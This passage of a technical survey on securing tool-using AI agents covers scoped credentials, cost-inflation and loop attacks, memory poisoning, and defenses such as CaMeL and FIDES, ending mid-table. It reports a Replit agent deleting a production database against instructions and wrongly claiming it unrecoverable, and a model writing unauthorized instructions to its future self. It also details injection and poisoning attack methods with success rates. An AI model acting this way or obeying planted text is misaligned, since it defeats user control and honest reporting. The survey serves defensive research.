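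With per-user identity, the document store in step 4 would receive a token limited to Ben's rights and refuse to return the salary file, and its log would name him. Per-user identity wouldn't help if the head of personnel asked the assistant to summarize an email containing an injection, because that user is allowed to read salaries. Goel also expects per-user tokens to be harder to manage and to complicate work when their scopes are narrow. Some tasks have no obvious user, such as a nightly report that runs while nobody is logged in.

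The company could add rules that software checks on every call, such as allowing the agent to pay only known suppliers and no more than $500 at a time. The July revision makes simple rules easier to apply because each web request now carries the tool's name in a header, outside the main message. A gateway between the client and the server can therefore block a tool without reading the rest of the request. The recipient and the amount are normally in the message itself. Developers can copy such values into headers too, but Zavodchik and colleagues warn that any secrets among them would then be visible to every system along the way that keeps logs.

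There is little direct evidence of how much these measures help. Goel found that simple defenses, such as a list of permitted tools and removing secrets from the environment, substantially reduced unsafe behavior. But Goel chose each defense to fit the situation it was tested in, and didn't test short-lived or per-user tokens, so the case for those tokens is based on how they work.

Yang and colleagues tested two ways to make agents choose narrower tools. Instructions to prefer narrow tools and to retry them before using stronger ones helped, but less so once the narrow tools had failed. Training on similar scenarios worked better. It cut the share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B chose an unnecessarily broad tool from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no change in its scores on general tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B's score on a test of tool selection fell a little more, from 79.4% to 76.1%. Qwen3-8B's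 error rate after training is still too high for training to replace limits on the token.

Stricter checks also make legitimate tasks fail. With Zhang and colleagues' screening model, agents completed about 13% fewer tasks. Wrongly blocked calls accumulate over long tasks. Jamshidi and colleagues' defense probably blocked 3 to 10% of harmless calls. If such mistakes were independent, a task with ten calls would have a 26 to 65% chance of at least one.

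An agent whose call is refused may switch to a more powerful tool. Yang and colleagues found that temporary errors pushed agents toward such tools, though they deliberately left permission errors out of their tests. A company that narrows one token but leaves a more powerful tool connected could find its agent using that tool more often. It would be safer to disconnect the tool and have the host ask the user for the missing permission when a call fails.

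## Denial of service: exhausting an agent's time, money or tools

An attacker's sole goal may be to make a tool fail. Denial of service only requires using up something the agent needs, and the attacker can do this without private data or extra authority.

### What an agent can run out of

Model providers usually charge by the token, so each call costs money whether or not it helps with the task. Tools often have quotas. If a search service allows 500 queries a day and one task uses them all, the agent can't search again until the next day.

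When long tool results fill the context to its maximum length, the host has to drop or summarize older text, possibly including part of the user's request. Every approval request also uses some of the human reviewer's limited attention.

### How a loop differs from a flood

In a traditional denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a server with traffic, often from many machines. The operator can count the requests and block their sources. An attack on an agent can require only one ordinary request. The user's own host makes all the later calls, with valid credentials and at a normal pace, so a filter that looks for bursts of traffic may miss the attack.

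A loop's cost also grows faster than its length. On each call the model has to process the whole context again, and the provider charges for it again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. If the first call reads *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T*, then *N* calls read a total of

*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T* tokens.

With *P* = 5,000 and *T* = 500, 20 calls use 195,000 input tokens and 100 calls use 2,975,000, so five times as many calls use about 15 times as much input. A single oversized result can also greatly increase the total. If the first of 20 calls returns 20,000 extra tokens, the model rereads them in each of the remaining 19 calls, which adds 380,000 tokens and nearly triples the total.

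### Overloads, loops and broken tools

An attacker can use an agent to overload a server. Shen and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to retrieve every record in a database and put them all in one reply. This ties up the database for all its users, even if the agent makes only one call.

An agent stays in a loop only if it has a reason to continue, such as a search result that always indicates more on the next page. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three agent setups, and in all of them the model decides whether to retry a failed call. A misleading error message can therefore prolong the task by prompting more retries.

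Loops also happen without an attacker. The model in *RADAgent* (2026), a system for automating genetic analysis, tended to repeat a tool call after finishing its task. A loop detector intervened 14 times and stopped the loop in 12 cases. In the other two, the loop continued until it reached the call limit.

A bad tool definition can make a tool unusable. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes a tool whose instructions contradict each other. An agent that follows them fails, rewrites its code and tries again, without ever completing the user's request. This is worse for agents that write and run code automatically, because a person has less chance to step in between attempts. An invalid parameter list can disable every tool, because the host usually sends the model all the tool definitions together and the provider may reject the whole request.

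### Making the user's model do a server's work

MCP's sampling feature lets a server send a request to the host, which runs the user's model and returns the answer. A server that summarizes files, for example, doesn't need its own model. But the user pays for the tokens, and *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that a malicious server can use the feature for arbitrary tasks of its own.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in a coding assistant. Its server summarized code as promised but also had the model write a story of about 1,000 words. The assistant condensed the output before displaying it, so the user saw only the summary, though other hosts might have shown the story. At $15 per million output tokens, 1,000 words cost about two cents, so the attack becomes expensive only if the server repeats it many times or requests much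 more text.

Model Context Protocol deprecated sampling and Roots in July 2026, and neither can be removed for at least twelve months. Model Context Protocol's *2577 deprecate roots sampling and logging* gives low adoption and complexity as the main reasons and lists better security as an expected benefit. Under the new version, a server can no longer send a sampling request on its own, and trying to do so raises an error in the official Python kit. The server must instead include the request in its reply to a tool call, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. For hosts that still support sampling, Unit 42 recommends limiting the tokens per request and the number of requests.

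### How much attacks have inflated costs

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models in a simulator on 464 queries that each needed one tool. They changed only the text the tool's server showed the model, so that the agent had to make several long calls before getting the normal result. The models generated 65 to 658 times as many tokens as usual.

The attack inflated the cost while leaving the final answer correct in 76 to 96% of queries, depending on the model and benchmark. Without an attack, the agents completed 84 to 100%. The researchers also asked the model to monitor itself and had two safety models read the whole exchange, but each monitor flagged less than 3% of the attacks. The long exchanges took up so much graphics memory that other users' unrelated work on the same machines ran at about half its normal speed.

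The multipliers depend as much on how many tokens a model uses on normal tasks as on how many it generates under attack. Mistral Large had the highest multiplier, going from 87 tokens to 57,255. Seed-32B had the lowest, even though it generated 85,037 tokens under attack, because it normally used 1,298.

*Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) reports much smaller increases in a full installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. With a malicious add-on, three models read 2.7 to 16.4 times as many input tokens as for a normal request. The increases were smaller partly because a real agent already reads a lot for an ordinary request (13,000 to 61,000 tokens here). The agents also wrote scripts to do some of the pointless work instead of generating it token by token. The two studies count different tokens, so their multipliers aren't directly comparable, but the lower figures are probably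 a better guide to what an OpenClaw user would pay.

Eight of the nine combinations of model and attack strength returned the expected result. In the ninth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 5.4 times as much as normal and failed. A user may notice the repeated calls in a chat window, but a scheduled task may show nothing until someone checks the logs or the bill.

Newer models remain vulnerable. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), which included runs on Claude Sonnet 5, studied attacks by malicious customers of business software whose provider pays for the model. On one task, the number of calls rose from 5 to 200, the most the test allowed, in all three repetitions. The largest increase in requests to the software was nearly 94-fold. The original tasks still passed their checks, and the MCP scanners the researchers tried raised no alerts. The researchers chose the tasks, so these results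 show what is possible rather than what is typical.

### What one task costs

Dong and Lu's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 imply prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If the 20-call task above reads 195,000 tokens and writes 200 per call (4,000 in all), it costs $0.585 for input and $0.06 for output, or $0.645 in total.

The table applies two of the cost multipliers that Dong and Lu measured. The first is for Sonnet under the lightest attack. The second is for Gemini 2.5 Pro under the heaviest attack, but the table applies it to Sonnet's prices.

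| Case | Cost per task | Cost of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $0.645 | $645 |
| Inflated 4.28 times | $2.76 | $2,761 |
| Inflated 14.79 times | $9.54 | $9,540 |
| Either attack, with a $1 cap | About $1 | About $1,000 |

The cap saves up to $8,540, but none of the 1,000 attacked tasks finishes. A $3 cap would not stop the smaller attack, so the tasks would finish, but at more than four times the normal price. These figures use list prices, and the real bill could be lower because providers often charge less for text the model has recently processed.

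### Limits and what they miss

A limit on steps is the simplest way to end a loop, but it doesn't limit the size of each step. If every result in the example were 10,000 tokens long, 25 calls would cost more than $9 in input alone. A limit on tokens or spending covers this case. Zhou and colleagues found that such limits capped the loss but didn't reliably stop the attack, which tended to use up whatever the limit allowed.

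Zhang, Xia and colleagues had the host check four limits before each new model call: total tokens, context growth, tool calls and spending. Together, the limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed. The context-growth limit usually triggered first, and it wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. Recorded attacks can't adapt, so the researchers also built attacks that stayed below the growth threshold. The other limits stopped these before any cost more than about $0.11.

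The host can also replace old tool results with short factual summaries. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents given these summaries completed 10 with one provider and 11 with another. When the host deleted the results instead, agents completed only 2 with each provider.

**Call rates and time-outs.** A rate limit caps how many calls a tool accepts per minute. It protects a server from overload, but a slow loop can stay below it indefinitely. A gateway can count calls to an MCP tool using the same web headers that let it block the tool. Even a single call can take too long. *GateTruth* (2026), which tests agents on chip design, checks its budgets only between calls, so one long call can exceed the budget before the next check. A time-out makes the host stop waiting for such a call, though the server may keep working on it.

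A circuit breaker blocks calls to a tool after repeated failures, then allows a trial call later to see whether the tool has recovered. This helps when a tool's definition is broken, but it would not help against Yu and colleagues' attack, in which every call succeeds.

**Separate quotas.** Shen and colleagues recommend quotas for each user and session, so that one person's runaway task doesn't use up everyone's allowance. *Agent libOS* (2026) keeps separate budgets for model calls, tool calls, file access and processor time. Before each model call, it reserves the maximum the call could use. It charges usage to the process that acted and to every process above it, so an agent can't get a fresh allowance by starting another agent.

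Few published mitigations cover denial of service, and public servers rarely include these limits. Zhang, Xia and colleagues audited the code of 95 public MCP repositories and found that 17 enforced at least one of their four kinds of limit, and only one limited cost. The maintainers of MCP's Python kit told them that the host is responsible for controlling how tool results return to the context. This seems right, since a server usually can't measure what the whole task has cost.

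Defenses against other attacks can also increase an agent's token use. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), agents attacked through poisoned tool descriptions used 1.61 million tokens to complete a set of tasks with no defense, 5.78 million with one defense (about 3.6 times as many), and 2.24 million with the paper's own defense.

### When a limit stops honest work

It is hard to set a spending limit that stops attacks but not legitimate tasks, because the cost of legitimate tasks varies widely. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive runs of a coding problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites a 30-fold difference in tokens between two runs of the same prompt. In the example above, a $1 cap would stop a run once it cost 56% more than expected.

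Step limits have the same problem. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, had a default limit of 25 steps in the comparison of agent setups. LangGraph counts model calls and rounds of tool use as separate steps, so a task that needs 20 model calls in sequence would stop after the 13th.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. A fixed limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 at the sixth turn. When that limit applied only if the context was also growing quickly, it interrupted none, but a $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven.

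In another test, the same $0.10 limit stopped 9 of 24 tasks, each after the agent had completed nine of its ten milestones. The user would have paid for nearly all the work and received no result. A second policy raised the limit to up to $0.16 once the host had verified progress. Agents completed 22 tasks under this policy, compared with 13 under the fixed limit. The larger budget may explain the improvement, so it is unclear whether checking progress helped.

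Reserving money can also delay legitimate tasks when several agents share a budget, because money reserved for one agent is unavailable to the others even if it is never spent. With the strict budgeting method in *Token Budgets* (2026), programs reserved a median of 6.2 times what they needed.

An attacker can push a task's cost just past a cap so that the host stops the task. If the cap covers a whole department for a month, a few inflated tasks could block everyone's work until the next month. A host can reduce the damage by saving the unfinished work and asking the user whether to continue.

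## State corruption: when the damage outlasts the task

Stopping a task ends a runaway loop but doesn't remove anything the agent has already saved. State corruption may cause no trouble until weeks later, when nobody remembers the email or web page that caused it.

### Memory, configuration and outside records

An agent's memory holds facts, preferences and summaries from earlier tasks. Many agents also have a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the host searches for passages relevant to the current request. The agent's configuration determines how it runs and includes its standing instructions, connected servers and saved permissions. Outside records are the files, databases and calendars that the agent changes through its tools.

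| State | How it changes | Who relies on it later | How someone notices damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and retrieval store | The agent saves a note, or someone adds a document | The model, which reads the entry as background knowledge | Usually through a wrong action, because few users read the store |
| Configuration | The user edits the settings, or an agent with file access does | The host, which applies the settings to every task | By comparing the settings with an approved copy |
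| Outside records | The agent calls a tool | Colleagues, customers and other software | Through missing or wrong data, often quickly if people use the record every day |

Configuration tampering can switch off other mitigations. In 2025, Embrace The Red showed that an injection could make GitHub's Copilot coding agent edit its own settings file so that it stopped asking the user for approval. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. The general remedy is to keep settings where the agent can't write to them, which seldom interferes with its work because an agent rarely has a good reason to change its own permissions. Memory is harder to protect because it is of little use to an agent that can't write to it.

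### The delay between storing and acting

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that a colleague has a new address.

1. The agent reads the email and saves the new address to memory.
2. The task ends, and the host clears the context.
3. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email that colleague.
4. The host searches the memory and adds the saved address to the context.
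5. The agent sends the message to the attacker.

In the second session, the context contains a short note from the agent's memory instead of the hostile email, and the note looks less suspicious than a stranger's message. Screening the email in the first session may not help either, because a false fact doesn't look like an instruction. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for injections, it flagged 85% of their bluntly worded attacks but only 6% of the polite or descriptive ones. A purpose-built filter flagged none of either kind.

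The attack fails if the agent doesn't save the text, if the memory search doesn't return it, or if the model ignores it. A single-session test doesn't measure whether any of these happen.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a test misses in *MemoryDojo*. They ran an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna through 93 sequences of 3 to 35 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In the first task of each sequence, they added one hostile text to a tool result, which an automated search had tuned to affect later tasks. Each later task began with a fresh context, so the text could affect it only through memory.

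| Memory system | Attack succeeded in the first session | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one later task affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

The last column is high partly because the attack had several chances to succeed in most runs. The share of later tasks is a fairer comparison, and it exceeds the first-session rate for all five systems. With untuned texts, it was lower than the first-session rate for all five. An operator therefore can't even tell from a one-session score whether the later risk is higher or lower.

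These runs started with an empty memory, so they probably overstate the risk for an established user. In a separate test on tasks from mixed domains, the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations. The attack then affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks, because each search could return many other entries instead of the poisoned ones. But it still affected at least one later task in 45% of the runs with Memora.

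### How much access the attacker needs

Early research assumed more access than most attackers have. In AgentPoison, published in 2024, the attacker could write to the agent's memory or knowledge base, and attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average with fewer than one record in 1,000 poisoned. MINJA, from 2025, dropped that assumption. Its attacker used the agent like any other user and got it to save the harmful records itself. The agent saved them more than 95% of the time, and about 70% of attacks reached their goal.

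Torres and colleagues call both sets of assumptions impractical because an outsider would need access to the memory store or the user's credentials. That criticism is fair for a personal assistant, but less so for a company assistant whose users all share one memory, since any employee would have the access that MINJA needs. If a retrieval store draws on an internal wiki, anyone who can edit the wiki has roughly the access that AgentPoison needs.

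The 2026 attacks require much less. In Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, the attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read. The researchers measured each stage separately on six models. For false memories meant to change what an agent does, the results were:

- Models with a memory tool saved the false memory in 6.5% of cases (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 97.0% (GPT-5.4).
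- When a later request was on a related topic, the memory search returned the entry 94 to 98% of the time. For unrelated requests, it did so 13 to 18% of the time.
- Once the entry was in the context of a related task, it changed the agent's behavior in 60 to 89% of cases.

Between 3% and 66% of these attacks succeeded end to end on related requests, depending on the model. Sonnet 4.6 did better mostly by refusing to save the text, since it still acted on 60% of the false memories that reached its context.

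Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the first stage on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked attacks that had already worked in their own tests, so these figures confirm that the attack works on deployed assistants but can't be used to estimate how often it would succeed.

Torres and colleagues (July 2026) planted hostile text in agents' memory using only an email or a calendar invitation. They tested five memory designs with four models in a simulated office. The agents saved about 98% of the hostile texts, and about 60% of attacks later changed what the agent did. The attacker had to guess what the user would ask for later, but a request like "send an email to the client" is easy to guess. A more doubtful assumption is that the agent reads and remembers every incoming message without being asked,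 which fits an always-on assistant better than a chatbot that the user opens occasionally.

Automation Switch's *how ai agent memory gets poisoned* reports that, over 60 days in early 2026, Microsoft found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to poison the memory of AI assistants. The companies probably wanted the assistants to recommend their products. The count doesn't show how many attempts worked.

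### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live production database with records on more than a thousand companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to make any changes. According to the agent, the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologized and promised to separate development and production databases automatically.

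Lemkin's instruction didn't protect the live database because the agent had credentials for it and could ignore the instruction. A filter for hostile text wouldn't have helped either, because there was no hostile text. Three measures would have prevented or limited the damage: credentials that give access only to test data, a person's approval for deletions, and backups that the agent can't delete. These measures work equally well when an injection causes the deletion, so they're a good place to start for an operator who can't tell which risk is greater.

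Agents can also corrupt their own memory through the summaries they write when a long task fills the context window. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 27 summaries containing unauthorized instructions in one training run of an unreleased model, and that at least one of them changed what the model did next. A host that trusts every summary because its own model wrote it would miss such instructions.

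An attack and an accident can leave the same entry in an agent's memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplier's PDF with payment details that are valid only until June 30. The agent saves the details without the date, and in July it pays an obsolete account. An attacker planted the text, but an honest supplier's PDF could lead to the same mistake. Storing an expiry date with each entry would help in both cases.

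### Recording where each memory came from

Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from. For example, a memory entry might be recorded as something the user said on Monday or something the agent took from a particular email. The host can show this record to the model, which may ignore it, or the host can enforce rules based on it.

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, compared the two approaches on six models, each handling 60 sessions of invented office work with 150 planted memories. The results for three of the models show how much they differed:

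| Model | No mitigation | Label shown | Label enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |

Under enforcement, a memory from an outside document couldn't trigger a payment or a message until the user confirmed it. The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. The rate rose to 15% when that user approved half of them. Showing the label was nearly enough for four of the six models, but an operator may not know in advance whether this will work for a new model.

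Enforcement makes agents involve the user more often, even when nobody attacks. Every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, down from between 89 and 100% without enforcement. Each honest fact from outside, such as a supplier's new account number, required one exchange with the user the first time the agent needed it. The 105 requests included fifteen such facts, which account for the remaining 14%. An agent that relies on more outside facts would need more of these exchanges, and one that works mostly from email could need many more.

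The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the mitigation. This limitation matters more for the figures with labels alone than for those with enforcement, which doesn't depend on wording.

### Approving writes and keeping sources apart

The host can also check entries before the agent saves them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving entries freely improves an agent's performance on long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities, so a stricter policy is likely to make the agent somewhat less useful.

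Torres and colleagues had a language model score each proposed memory entry on points such as its source, whether it contained an instruction and whether it contradicted other memories. A second model then looked for signs that the entry had manipulated the first. With three of the four models tested, this cut the share of hostile texts saved to about 15%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share was still 77% because the small model struggled with the checklist. Adding a similar check at retrieval brought overall attack success below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama, with only a small loss in the agents' accuracy. The researchers didn't test attackers who knew about the checks.

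That omission could matter. Pulipaka and colleagues added optimized instructions telling models not to save memories based solely on a document's contents. On Kimi K2.6, the instructions cut the share of false preferences and beliefs saved from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to this defense raised it to 64.6%.

The user could approve each write instead, but at the time of the write they have little reason to care whether a supplier's address is right. Motwani's approach of asking when the agent is about to use the entry seems better, because the user sees the value and its source just before the payment.

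Separate stores for separate sources also keep the host from merging trusted and untrusted entries, as memory systems regularly do when entries share a topic. If the host merges a user's statement with an attacker's claim from an email, labeling the result trusted gives the claim the user's authority, while labeling it untrusted removes that authority from the user's statement. Motwani observed user statements losing authority this way when labels were shown but not enforced. The agent asked for a fact, merged the answer with an untrusted entry, and later asked again. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80 of 155 exchanges with the user concerned something the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries apart ended the repeated questions.

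### Integrity checks

Hashes and signatures can reveal changes to stored data, as well as protect tool definitions. They work well for configuration, because approved settings seldom change and any difference is worth investigating. They are less useful for memory, because a poisoned entry normally arrives through the agent's own save function and so has a valid signature. In memory, they detect only direct edits to the store, as in AgentPoison.

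*MemLineage* (2026) combines signatures, which show that an entry is unaltered, with a graph that records which entries the model derived from which others. The graph can show that a harmless-looking summary depends on a stranger's email. Checking content is a poor substitute for this record because a plausible false fact contains nothing suspicious.

### Rolling back a poisoned memory

A snapshot is a copy of the state at one moment, and a rollback restores it. If an agent has just deleted a database, restoring the latest snapshot is usually the right response. Memory is harder to restore, because people often discover poisoned entries only after the agent has saved legitimate ones.

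Suppose the host takes a snapshot of an agent's memory on Monday night. On Tuesday, a hostile email leads the agent to save a false billing address for a client. On Thursday, the agent merges everything it knows about the client into a summary, and on Friday it sends an invoice to the false address. The following week, the client asks where the invoice is. The user now has three options:

| Entry | Built from | Delete entry 2 only | Restore Monday's snapshot | Delete entry 2 and all that depends on it |
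|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Client prefers Fridays (Monday) | User | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| 2. False billing address (Tuesday) | Email | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| 3. Budget is $40,000 (Wednesday) | User | Stays | Goes | Stays |
| 4. Client summary (Thursday) | Entries 1, 2 and 3 | Stays, with the false address | Goes | Goes, and the host rebuilds it from 1 and 3 |
| 5. Invoice sent to that address (Friday) | Entry 4 | Stays, with the false address | Goes | Moves to a log that the agent can't search |
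| 6. Client moves offices in December (Saturday) | User | Stays | Goes | Stays |

Deleting only entry 2 leaves the false address in two other places. Such spread is common. In the MemoryDojo runs with tuned texts, 37 to 63% of the memory searches that returned poison drew at least some of it from entries that the agent had written or altered after the original attack. Restoring the snapshot removes every copy of the address, but it removes the budget and the office move as well. It also erases the record of the invoice, which the user needs to find out what went wrong.

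The last option works best, and the order of its steps matters. The host should first stop the agent from using or saving memories about this client, or the agent may copy the false address again during the repair. It should then save a copy of the poisoned store as evidence, follow the links from entry 2, delete or move what depends on it, and rebuild the summary. A final search for the false address would catch copies that the links missed.

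All of this requires a link from entry 4 back to entry 2. If the host recorded only that the agent wrote the summary, the summary can't be traced any further. When Motwani withdrew every malicious document at the end of the runs, 67 to 93% of the planted items that agents had saved were still in memory if the entries had no provenance, and none remained if they did. The provenance labels covered whole sessions, though, so legitimate facts saved in the same session as a malicious document would also have been deleted. Motwani didn't measure how many.

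Chen and colleagues did check for such losses. They tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, asking agents that had saved a malicious memory to repair their memory later. The agents removed or neutralized the poison and kept every required honest entry in only 56.1% of cases. *memorywire* (2026), which describes a standard format for memory operations, compared seven recovery procedures using a score that is zero both for doing nothing and for wiping the store. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. It eliminated four of the five kinds of poison, all but the kind "entangled" with other entries.

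Some memory systems mark an outdated entry as revoked instead of deleting it. This preserves the history, but it only helps if the memory search enforces the mark. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five systems and found that none enforced revocation in every case. Two systems could return a revoked policy along with its replacement, one system by default and the other after a settings change. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The host should therefore check that an entry is still valid each time it reads it.

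Repairing the memory doesn't undo what the agent did with it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording dependencies across tools and actions as well as memories, so that the user can find the misdirected invoice and any contact card or payment form that the agent filled in with the same address. The user can correct the card and the form but can't take back the invoice, and has to warn the client before someone else uses the invoice to request payment.

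## Mitigations that act on several categories at once

Nobody can recall an invoice sent to the wrong recipient, so it is better to block harmful tool calls before they run. Most of the mitigations so far target one category. Classifiers screen for injections, scoped credentials limit borrowed authority, and budgets cap spending. Broader designs control something that several kinds of attack depend on, such as the agent's plan, the data that moves between its tools, the operating system it runs on, or the user's consent.

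### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

If an agent decides on all its steps before it reads any untrusted text, the text can't add a step. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies this idea by dividing the agent between two language models, as Willison had proposed in 2023. One model plans the steps and never sees untrusted text, while the other, the quarantined model, reads that text but has no tools.

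*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a short plan for a user's request to find Bob's email address in the team's chat channel and tell him the meeting is at 3 p.m.

1. The planner reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address and send him the message.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the first step. It stores the channel's messages without showing them to the planner, and records where they came from and who may read them.
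3. The interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model and asks for an email address. It stores the answer along with the record of sources and readers.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a rule for the sending tool. The rule is a small function that checks the call's arguments and their records, and either allows or denies the call.
5. If the rule allows the call, the interpreter sends the message.

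Suppose someone has posted text in the channel telling agents to forward the user's files. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it can't forward anything, and the program has no forwarding step. But the attacker can still get the quarantined model to return a false address for Bob. The program then runs as planned and sends the message to the attacker.

Only the rule in step 4 can stop this, for example by refusing any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. But Bob's real address came from the same source, so the rule would refuse it too. The user would have to confirm the address, or the planner would have to look it up in a trusted address book.

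Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that traces the possible paths through the program before it starts. The check rejects the program if any path breaks a rule, for example by disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. The planner then gets a description of the offending path and can rewrite the program. This avoids starting tasks that would fail partway through, but the check may reject some safe programs because it handles loops conservatively.

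### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several specialized agents. They ran 949 attacks against each model and used no rules on tool calls, so the results show the effect of fixed plans alone.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
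| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, and the applicant database contains an injection. The coordinating agent's planner never reads the injection, but its program pastes the summary into the instructions for the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treats the whole text as the user's request, and the agent emails the applicants' data to an outsider.

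Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, makes agents pass data separately from instructions. An attacker could also influence the plan through an agent's memory, if the host loads a poisoned note into the planner's context as trusted text before the planner writes the plan.

On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. Most of the failures occurred because the agent couldn't add a step when a tool's result showed that it needed one.

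*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a larger loss of utility with CaMeL. None of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 honest tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test, which may have lowered its score.

The rules account for some of the tasks CaMeL fails to complete, but it is much weaker against attacks without them. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL running on the model MiMo-v2.5 with the rules off. With the rules on, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The near-zero attack success rates that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured without rules therefore don't apply to every kind of attack.

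GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the table without CaMeL, which lowers task completion by 13 points. The main reason to use CaMeL anyway is that these attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who adapts to a model may find wording that works, as wunderwuzzi did with Claude Code, but that wording cannot influence CaMeL's planner because the planner never reads it.

With suitable rules, CaMeL protects against injection and against exfiltration, privilege escalation and state corruption caused by injection. It should also prevent some denial of service, because its interpreter doesn't accept open-ended loops. For example, a search result that always indicates there is another page can't keep the agent running forever.

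This defense does not prevent tool shadowing, because the planner reads every tool description as trusted text. In Li and Gao's email attack, the planner could copy the attacker's address from the adding tool's description into its program. Nikolaou and colleagues' check would then treat that address as trusted, as it does any fixed value the planner writes.

### Labels that travel with the data

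*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan one step at a time. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter of each label. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana, Boris and Carla may read a contract, and Boris, Carla and Dana may read a budget, then the readers of a summary of both are

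{Ana, Boris, Carla} ∩ {Boris, Carla, Dana} = {Boris, Carla}.

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against two rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. It may send data only to people on the data's list of readers. If the agent tries to email the summary to Ana, the software blocks the call, even though Ana is allowed to read the contract.

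For tools that send data, an operator can require that only one of the two rules be met. According to *Flowsh* (2026), which applies such labels to an agent's command line, data can then go to someone who isn't on the list, but only if no attacker could have influenced the decision. A user can therefore share a document with a new accountant without first changing its labels.

FIDES stores untrusted tool results in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. With labels alone, the first email from outside would make the whole context untrusted, and the agent couldn't take any consequential action after reading it. The planner can pass a variable's name to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, and it can limit the answer to yes or no. Opening a variable makes the planner's context untrusted.

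On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its rules off. With the rules on, none succeeded against FIDES, but none succeeded against the ordinary agent with labels and rules either. The rules provide the security, and the variables mainly help the agent complete more tasks under those rules:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
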